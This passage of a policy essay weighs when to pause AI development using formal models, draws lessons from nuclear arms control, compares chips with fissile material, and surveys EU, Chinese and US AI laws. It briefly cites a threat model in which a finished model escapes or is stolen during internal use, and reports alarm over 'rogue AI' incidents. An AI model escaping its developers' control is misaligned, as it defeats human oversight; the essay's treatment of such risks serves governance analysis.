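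His conclusions change most if safety research achieves little. If it achieves nothing, a rule that cuts the share of computing power for more capable models raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in operation longer. The ceiling can also raise the probability, by about 20 points in one version of the calculation where safety research has a quarter of its fitted productivity.

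The ceiling also limits risk less than it seems to. A hazard of 0.0492 means a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month, and 30 months at that level would bring the cumulative chance to about 77%. The policy's cumulative risk is much lower only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

Gan assumes that the lab obeys the rule, that somebody can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the final model exists. The last assumption is doubtful because the final model would presumably stay in use.

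### When a later pause is worth more

In Gan's model, an early pause is generally better than a late one. If the lab stops development for 12 months at the start, moves the freed computing power to safety research and then follows its original development path, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later model, and the first model, which the lab keeps during the pause, is not very dangerous. The benefit shrinks as the pause starts later, and from about month 16 a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the lab is holding a dangerous model and has little development left for the research to protect.

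The best time to pause is later if stronger models make safety research more productive and old knowledge becomes obsolete. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and that half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause moves to just after month nine. Pausing late rather than early lowers the probability of catastrophe modestly, from 30% to 27%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a stronger case for pausing late. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and compares how long they can expect to live if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives at different dates. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen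 the average life as long as the probability of catastrophe, *x*, satisfied

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* below about 97%.

If launch can be delayed, the safety gained by waiting has to be weighed against the people who die in the meantime, roughly 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left. As a rule of thumb, waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a similar trade-off and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

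In Bostrom's model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so launching early is better unless the risk is so extreme that nobody should ever launch. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest delays.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady safety progress. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. He therefore assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months after AGI arrives, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that.

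Suppose, in an invented example, that the probability of catastrophe is 40% and that politics allows only one year of delay. Pausing for a year before AGI is built cuts the probability by a tenth, to 36%, while pausing for a year once the system is finished cuts it by half, to 20%. About the same number of people die during either year, so the later pause is worth far more. An early pause that left no political support for a later one would be a serious mistake.

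For many of the settings Bostrom tries, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is best to speed up development first to reach the productive period sooner. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A person can therefore regard AI as very dangerous and still oppose limiting training today, contrary to the tendency Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

Bostrom's pause comes between development and deployment, and a release condition could achieve it without setting a date. In one version of his model, researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. A fixed delay can't adjust to the results in this way. But the policy works only if the developer will act on a bad result, and a company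 that has just built AGI would probably feel more pressure to launch than ever.

The pause also has to be fairly safe. In Bostrom's main model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch. If METR is right that somebody may steal a model or it may escape during internal use, the finished system is already dangerous while researchers study it. Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is available, and finds that the best pause is shorter in that case. Gan directly counts the danger of holding the model, which is one reason late pauses do so badly in his calculations.

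The largest omission is people not yet born. For people alive today, a fifty-year delay is nearly as bad as a permanent one, but for humanity as a whole it may be a small sacrifice for a lower risk of extinction. Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed that very long delays could be best from that point of view. In a note to the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left this perspective for future work and that an overall judgement would also have to include other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

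A reader who gives weight to future generations should therefore not adopt Bostrom's short delays. The argument for pausing when safety research is most productive does not depend on whose lives count, although a longer total delay would allow an early pause as well as a late one.

### A speed or a date rather than a stage

In all these models, the value of time depends on what people do with it. A pause in which nobody learns anything or makes models safer usually has drawbacks and may increase the danger. Gan finds an exception, in which growing computing power lets a lab move through the dangerous stages faster after an early pause. Greater danger makes useful time more valuable, but we can't tell from the level of danger when that time will be most useful.

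In most of the models, the policy choice is also a speed or a date rather than a legal stage. It is a pace of adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman, a maximum level for each period in Koh and Sanguanmoo, and a date of launch in Bostrom. Gan comes closest to a choice of stage, since some of his rules restrict research on stronger models but not service to customers. Gans's paper on the direction of research also comes closer than most, as it compares restrictions on research with liability for later harm.

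To set a speed by law, a government has to decide which activity to slow down. If the main danger is step hazard, a limit on training addresses it, unlike a limit on sales. If regulators can learn about a harm only from customers, a limit on sales may delay that learning.

The formal models barely address proliferation. Gan represents a rival only by a deadline, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a single firm that controls how fast the technology advances, so neither covers a world in which an AI model's weights have already spread.

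## What nuclear history shows about control at each stage

Rivalry between states and the spread of technology have dominated nuclear policy since 1939. Developing a nuclear weapon means designing, building and testing it. Deploying it means placing it where armed forces can fire it, but does not include firing it.

### Secrecy and the plan of 1946

Physicists made the first attempt at control, before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to withhold their results on nuclear fission because he feared that Germany would use them. A French team published anyway. But in 1940, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. The idea could have attracted Germany because such a bomb does not require separating uranium isotopes.

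In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) compares two assessments of this secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best, though he probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists think harder about the uses of their work. Toby Ord is more sceptical, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system, since key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

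Szilard's request was only partly a control on development. It might have kept the bomb from Germany, but it did not stop the United States from building one.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share nuclear knowledge with the Soviet Union, in the hope of an "open world" where no country could arm in secret. In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal instead proposed giving an international authority a monopoly. It would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and do all the dangerous work itself. The group had considered letting each country develop nuclear energy under inspection, but saw "no prospect of security" in that, because inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for and national rivalry would turn the doubtful cases into disputes. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a state with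 its own enrichment plant would be in breach, whatever reason it gave for having one.

Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946 that added punishments no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

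In work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet refusal to a belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when people seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The episode shows how hard it was to reach agreement, but because the authority never existed, we can't tell whether it would have caught cheats.

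### Test bans

A test ban restricts the last step of development. A country may trust a simple bomb without testing it, but it can hardly trust a new and complicated design.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after protests about the effects on health and the environment. The nuclear-armed states kept testing underground so that they could develop new weapons, according to *30 years later* (2026), a history by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed on a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They argued for years about how to check compliance, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, with measurements at the test sites.

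The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states had ratified by September 2026, but nine of the 44 were not among them. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

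Countries have nevertheless almost stopped testing nuclear weapons. They have carried out more than 2,000 tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. A monitoring network is used to detect explosions even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. More than 90% of the network's 337 facilities are operating, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

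The 1996 test-ban treaty only partly explains the restraint on nuclear testing. The United States and Russia had stopped testing several years earlier, and both had enough data from past tests to maintain and modernise their weapons without further testing. The restraint is also fragile. In late 2025 both countries threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which they deny.

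### Keeping the bomb to a few states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 accepted that five states already had nuclear weapons and tried to stop the number from growing. Every other party promises not to acquire them and accepts inspections. In return, it gets help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. For most of the world, the NPT is therefore also a verified ban on development. Almost every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan have not, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

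Nine states now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. By that standard the treaty has done well, though the forecast may have been too gloomy. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the superpowers also protected states that complied and threatened states that did not, which makes the treaty's own effect hard to isolate. They also credit international norms for much of the restraint, since few countries have built the bomb even though it has become easier to build.

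The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, consider these safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. The IAEA has detected several violations and helped to reverse them, except in North Korea. Afina and Lewis still counted Iran among the successes in 2023, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors can report a suspicious programme, but governments decide how to respond.

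South Africa built its nuclear bombs undetected. It was outside the NPT at the time, so this was a failure of intelligence more than of the treaty's inspections. It later destroyed the bombs, and its foreign minister calls it the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026).

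Groups of exporting states also control proliferation by agreeing not to sell sensitive equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear technology, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles. These arrangements are easier to set up than a treaty because they do not need the buyer's consent. But they tend to weaken when the threat seems to recede, because exporters want the sales. After the Cold War, the strict Western system of export controls gave way to the looser Wassenaar Arrangement of 42 states. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that non-proliferation may need more maintenance as the risk of catastrophe shrinks.

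The NPT remains in force but is under strain. Its parties review it every few years and must reach consensus. According to The Straits Times' *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*, the 2015 review failed largely because the United States opposed plans for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and the 2022 review failed mainly because Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports a third failure in a row in May 2026, after negotiators had already dropped any mention of North Korea's programme from the text.

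### Limits on deployed weapons and on use

From 1972 the superpowers also agreed to limit the missiles and warheads they had ready to fire. A 1987 treaty eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, was the last agreement on long-range weapons. It allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, with on-site inspections (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*).

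New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. Russia says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and that it got no answer. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. In October Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with the Russian and Chinese presidents.

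While these agreements lasted, the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the superpowers could accept limits because they had little reason to race. Once each could retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little to its security. Each could also use satellites to count the other's silos and bombers without its permission.

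No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is the most important success at any stage, and the hardest to explain. A norm that makes nuclear attack unthinkable may be part of the reason, but fear of retaliation would produce the same result. Little law supports the norm. China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States and Russia have kept that option open.

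### Who wanted early control

Nuclear history gives the claim that fear leads to a preference for early control some of its best support, and also a serious problem.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the American government asked a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee unanimously advised against it. Six of the eight members present thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because its destructive power had no natural limit and it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite all countries to promise not to build it. They thought other countries would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the promise.

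These advisers feared the hydrogen bomb and wanted to stop its development, as the claim would predict. But they also recommended making more atomic bombs, and argued that the existing stock would be an adequate reply to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. They may have found it easier to oppose the hydrogen bomb because they thought they could do without it.

Edward Teller and others were more afraid of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, so they wanted an American one as soon as possible. President Truman sided with them in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a year.

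Szilard feared the atomic bomb, but the stage at which he wanted restraint depended on who he thought would have it. A few months after he asked physicists to keep their results secret, he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt about a German bomb and urged the government to support uranium research. In 1945, with Germany defeated, he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender.

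The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, seems to support the claim more clearly. It prohibits the development, testing, production, possession and use of nuclear weapons. Concern about the humanitarian effects of a nuclear war was a major reason for it. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review began on 30 November 2026.

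None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty. At the same review, South Africa's foreign minister argued that growing instability made eliminating nuclear weapons more urgent, while several nuclear-armed states have responded to the same instability by enlarging their arsenals. Most parties had no bombs to begin with, so they gave up little by joining. We can't tell how much of their support comes from greater fear and how much from having less to lose.

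People who fear the bomb in anyone's hands have often wanted to stop its development, while those who mainly fear that a rival will get it first have often wanted to speed it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim about AI does not distinguish between these two fears, and neither would a survey whose only question was "How dangerous is this technology?"

### Is there a precedent for limiting development?

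Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that major powers have never clearly agreed to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits under the NPT, but they could rely on a major power for protection.

A treaty refutes the claim only if it satisfies four conditions, and the main candidates compare as follows.

| Treaty | Limits development | Binds major powers | Verified | Powerful weapon without a substitute |
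|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Partly | Yes, until 2002 | Yes | Doubtful |
| 150-kiloton test limit (1974) | Partly | Yes | Yes, from 1990 | Partly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Partly | Not in force | By monitoring | Partly |

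The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits development, but the major powers already had a better weapon of mass destruction in nuclear weapons. British analysts thought that biological weapons would add negligible deterrence "next to the megaton bomb", and they could also harm the side that used them. The governments signed even though they did not believe they could verify a ban, because a violation would not be a critical threat. The Soviet Union then flagrantly violated the convention.

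The Outer Space Treaty bars states from stationing nuclear weapons in space. Verification was simple because anyone can see what is in orbit, and the superpowers had largely given up on such weapons by the time of the treaty. The treaty also limits only deployment, so states can still develop a weapon for space and keep it on the ground.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited both the deployment and the development of defences against nuclear missiles. Article V prohibited developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, so for thirty years the superpowers had a treaty limit on developing a weapon that either might have wanted. Emery-Xu and colleagues omit this part when they describe the treaty as restricting the deployment of something that did not yet work. In their view, the United States withdrew when the technology began to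 look viable. The withdrawal still supports the wider point that such limits may not survive once the weapon becomes useful.

The Chemical Weapons Convention meets three of the conditions. It prohibits development, the United States, Russia and China all belong to it, and its inspections are intrusive. The claim still holds only because these countries had other powerful weapons to use instead. The condition about substitutes is reasonable, since states give up a weapon more readily if they have an alternative, but it also makes the claim hard to refute. Whenever a major power gives something up, a critic can usually find another weapon that made the loss easier to accept.

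The test bans are a better challenge because they concern the nuclear bomb itself, which has no substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues present their appendix as a full list of arms control treaties, but it includes only the 1996 test ban and not those of 1963 and 1974. Their article discusses none of the three. The 1974 test limit bound both superpowers, restrained their development of large warheads and eventually included on-site measurement.

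The test bans do not refute the claim in its strict form, because the superpowers had substitutes for the tests, though not for the bomb itself. They had already tested large warheads before they accepted the 150-kiloton limit, and they could still test new designs below it. By the 1990s they could also use old test results and computer simulations instead of new explosions. The bans set a narrower precedent, in which major powers that already have a formidable weapon stop one detectable step towards a better one.

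The AI equivalent of a limit on nuclear testing would be a ceiling on the next increase in training compute, agreed by countries that already have powerful models. Compliance would be harder to verify, because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, while a training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data centre.

The claim rests on evidence from a few powers over a few decades, and the lack of a precedent doesn't prove that something is impossible. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev seriously discussed far-reaching verified limits in 1986. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a technology with intelligence has no precedent either.

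### A club or a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues use this record to derive two main alternatives to verified limits on development. Under the first, which they call NPT+, a small club of states keeps the technology, prevents its spread and agrees on norms for using it, and states outside the club get economic help in return. For AI, outsiders might use advanced models over the internet without receiving the weights.

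A club is easier to form than a cap on development because it preserves the lead of the states that have to agree to it. It is also easier to monitor, since tracking goods across a border is less intrusive than inspecting what a rival does at home. Cheating is also less tempting, because a tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first.

But a club divides the world into haves and have-nots, and its members may ignore violations by friendly states. It also fails if its members continue to endanger everybody. Limits on warheads worked because an extra warhead eventually brought little advantage. If a more capable AI model always brings an advantage, the members will keep racing and cutting corners, and having fewer of them will reduce the danger but not remove it.

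The second alternative is an international monopoly, which would revive the plan of 1946. One body would do all the most advanced work, with control over the supply of advanced chips and perhaps secrecy about training methods. Inspectors would not need to judge the purpose of each training run, because nobody else would have enough computing power for a dangerous one. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a monopoly would make it much easier to limit development.

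Another argument for a monopoly is that it would avoid a drawback of caps. A cap may hold several rivals just below the limit, where each could gain a great deal by crossing it. With a monopoly, the lead might become so large that nobody would try to catch up. This may be more realistic for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because AI has large economies of scale.

The danger is that the body, or a state that captures it, would hold enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a training run might require digital keys from several major powers, and that the data centres be put in a vulnerable place so that any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. If even modest models could help someone make a biological weapon, a monopoly at the frontier would not be enough without some form of global verification.

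They consider NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral options because it has the strongest precedent, though they think it is too soon to say which option would work best. NPT+ would leave the leading developers free to train whatever they liked, so it would do little about harm that arises in training, which is a problem for people who fear development most. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, since it consists mainly of one treaty that two superpowers had their own strong reasons to enforce.

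### How far the analogy extends to AI

Hatz examines how researchers use nuclear history to think about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, and followed up their references. She kept 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear case. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations. This is a sensible way to map the lessons, but it probably leaves out critics who reject the analogy outright, and it can't show whether nuclear history is a better guide than, say, aviation.

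The works fall into four problem areas. The studies of Szilard and the Baruch Plan belong to the first, the early years of a powerful technology.

Work on AI and international security often borrows ideas from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence in which no rival seeks dominance alone because the others could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Stafford and colleagues build a model that combines arms races and patent races, and find that investing in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

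The third area is international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a popular model, but most of these works also stress its limits, such as weak enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Baker is more hopeful, arguing that if inspectors focus on chips and prepare their methods in advance, they could reduce the problem to one that nuclear inspectors have already handled. Hickey concludes from the 1987 missile treaty that verification depends on being able to tell permitted systems from prohibited ones.

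Work in the fourth area, domestic safety, draws on the regulation of nuclear power rather than weapons. Wasil and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their work keeps certain risks below a fixed threshold. Others study liability for accidents and the reporting of near misses. This part of the literature is the most optimistic, and its proposals don't require agreement between rivals.

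Hatz defends the analogy even though AI differs greatly from the bomb. In her view, it supplies concepts for describing a rivalry, helps identify what will not work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. The second use is the most convincing, because a researcher who finds out why IAEA inspections would fail for software has learned something about AI. The third is weaker. Serious people proposed a world monopoly in 1946, which makes it respectable to propose one now but is no reason to think it would work, especially since the 1946 proposal was never carried out.

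Critics mostly object to copying nuclear institutions, and their best arguments concern control at particular stages. One is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so controlling it early would restrict medicine, software and much else along with the dangerous uses. By contrast, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), countries could restrict nuclear technology without giving up much, because nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

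Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a hard line between civil and military use, since a power plant does not need bomb-grade uranium, whereas a model that helps chemists find drugs can also help somebody make a nerve agent. They exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to keep returning. Still, inspectors can at least measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they have no comparable way to measure what a model is for.

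The commentary in AI Frontiers also argues that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI grows gradually with performance. A nuclear treaty can therefore depend on whether a country has the bomb, but an AI treaty would have to set a threshold, and states just below it may already have most of the benefit.

Private companies also dominate AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They think this makes control harder because more actors look for loopholes. But companies are easier to regulate than states, so this difference may help domestic regulation while it complicates a treaty.

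Klyman and Piliero's strongest point is that models are easy to copy. A country that receives reactors, centrifuges and scientists from abroad is likely to attract notice, but one that downloads a published model is not. This is a good argument both against relying on a treaty like the NPT to control finished models and for acting earlier. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments could limit who builds the most advanced models, but they mostly emphasise norms of behaviour. They do suggest that countries could notify each other before large training runs, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to do before dangerous manoeuvres.

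Afina and Lewis object that the danger of AI is disputed, whereas everyone knew after Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon could do. In 2023, they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic or existential risk. They would prefer a release condition, with staged release and audits as for new medicines. The evidence has grown since 2023, but experts still disagree about the gravest risks, which makes it harder to agree on controls. Yet agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons did not lead to early control of them. The 1946 plan failed within about a year and a half of Hiroshima, and the NPT took another two decades.

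### Chips and fissile material

Most plans to control AI development through its inputs treat advanced chips like fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. The analogy is close in some respects and poor in others.

| Point of comparison | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary? | Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without it | Frontier training needs them in large numbers, but better algorithms reduce the number for a given result |
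| Who can make it? | Few states can do so on an industrial scale | A few companies dominate, though competitors are trying to catch up |
| How much does it take? | A few kilograms for a bomb | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for a frontier model |
| How easily can inspectors find it? | It leaves traces with a distinctive signature | Chips emit no radiation and resemble other electronics |
| How widely do civilians use it? | In a limited number of facilities | Across the economy |
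| How long does it last? | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | Chips become outdated within years |
| Does each copy of the product need more? | Yes, for every bomb | Copying a model needs none, though running it does |

The critics are right that chips are a weaker bottleneck than fissile material. Physics limits how far engineers can reduce the amount of material a bomb needs. But the computing power required to train a given model falls every year, and a developer can also use fewer chips for longer. A threshold therefore prevents less and less unless regulators lower it. Less specialised chips might also partly replace the best ones, and governments would find them much harder to restrict because the whole economy needs them.

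Chips are currently easier to control because their production is concentrated. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using ASML's machines. Commentators in AI Frontiers expect this concentration to be temporary, since export controls give the excluded country a strong reason to develop its own chips. They also cite large-scale smuggling of chips to China as evidence that the controls are already being evaded. Suppliers of nuclear equipment faced the same problem, and their controls delayed some programmes but did not stop Pakistan or North Korea.

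The critics say less about quantity. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors have to notice very small losses. A developer cannot train a frontier model with a few chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of them needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. Regulators may therefore miss thousands of smuggled chips and still notice a frontier project, as long as its owner keeps the chips together. But Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through computing power, accept that a single chip is harder to find than radioactive material.

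Chips also have a short useful life. A country that stole plutonium decades ago still has it, but a developer with smuggled chips needs new ones every few years to stay near the frontier. Export controls on chips can therefore regain some of their effect after chips are smuggled, at least until the excluded country can make good chips itself.

The last difference in the table is the most serious. Each bomb needs fissile material, so controlling that material limits the number of bombs even after the design is known. Soviet spies obtained the American design in 1945, but the Soviet Union still took four years to test a bomb, in large part because it had to find uranium and produce plutonium. Training an AI model takes many chips, but running the finished weights takes far fewer, so a thief who steals the weights can use the model without the chips needed to train it.

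## Where existing and proposed laws take effect

Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most existing governance concerns deployment. Checking this means reading each law to find whom it binds, what event starts each duty, and what officials can do about a company that worries them. Officials may be able to stop training, spread, release or use, but often they can only demand a document.

Several laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold usually determines which companies owe a duty, though it is easily mistaken for a limit on training. Suppose a law requires a safety report when a model above 10^26 is released. A company may train with a hundred times as much compute without anyone's permission, as long as it writes the report. A law that prohibited training above 10^26 would limit training itself, but no major AI power has passed one.

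### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI at deployment. Under Article 2(8), it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Its bans, such as the one on social scoring, prohibit selling or using a system. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must check their training data and pass an assessment, but only if they intend to put the system to use.

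The duties for the largest general-purpose models start earlier. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it. Providers may know this before training ends because, according to the Act's preamble, they allocate computing power well in advance. They must also test the model, protect it against theft, report serious incidents, and assess risks from its development, sale and use. A voluntary code of practice adds lighter tests during development, at points the company chooses.

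Suppose a company learns on 1 February that a model it is training will pass 10^25 operations, and plans to sell it in Europe in October. It should notify the Commission by 15 February and test the model before October, but the Commission can't block the training run. If the company decides in September to keep the model for its own researchers, most of the duties probably never take effect. Under the preamble, they apply once a model is placed on the market, and purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights.

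Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has strong powers over the European market, but they do not include ordering a company to stop a training run. A company that expects a recall may still decide not to pay for the training.

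Older laws sometimes affect training more directly. In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, Meta paused plans to train models on European users' posts. In August, X suspended similar training after the regulator took it to court. Neither case concerned the dangers of powerful AI, and both companies could go on training with other data.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, so in practice chatbots need official approval before release. The rules also require training data to come from lawful sources, but only for public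 services. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

Another set of Chinese rules applies at an earlier stage. Under research ethics measures in force since December 2023, an ethics committee must approve certain AI projects and outside experts must then review them, including models that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems whose decisions affect safety or health. On paper, reviewers can stop the development of such a model. The measures have no compute threshold, and the mobilisation of public opinion is a rather different risk from the catastrophes that Emery-Xu and colleagues had in mind.

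### Two American attempts to start with training

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

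These duties could begin before training and applied whether or not the company planned to release the model. But the order only let the government collect the information and gave it no power to refuse a training run. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the trained model, or using it for anything except training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm such as mass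 casualties. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

These were binding conditions on training, since a developer that started training without a working shutdown capability would have broken the law. But they didn't cap compute or require official approval before a training run.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, which is an argument for regulating at deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he had revived parts of the bill by executive order amid alarm over incidents with rogue AI. In his case, more concern and more support for early control went together, but he is also widely expected to run for president,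 so concern may not be his only reason.

### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe its approach in *Trust but Verify* as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. They present it as a response to a version of Collingridge's dilemma. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, and they do not think it should be final.

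SB 53 binds companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

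The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. A company that keeps a model in-house for a year may therefore have to send the state four summaries, whereas the European duties might never apply. But the state cannot order the company to stop using the model.

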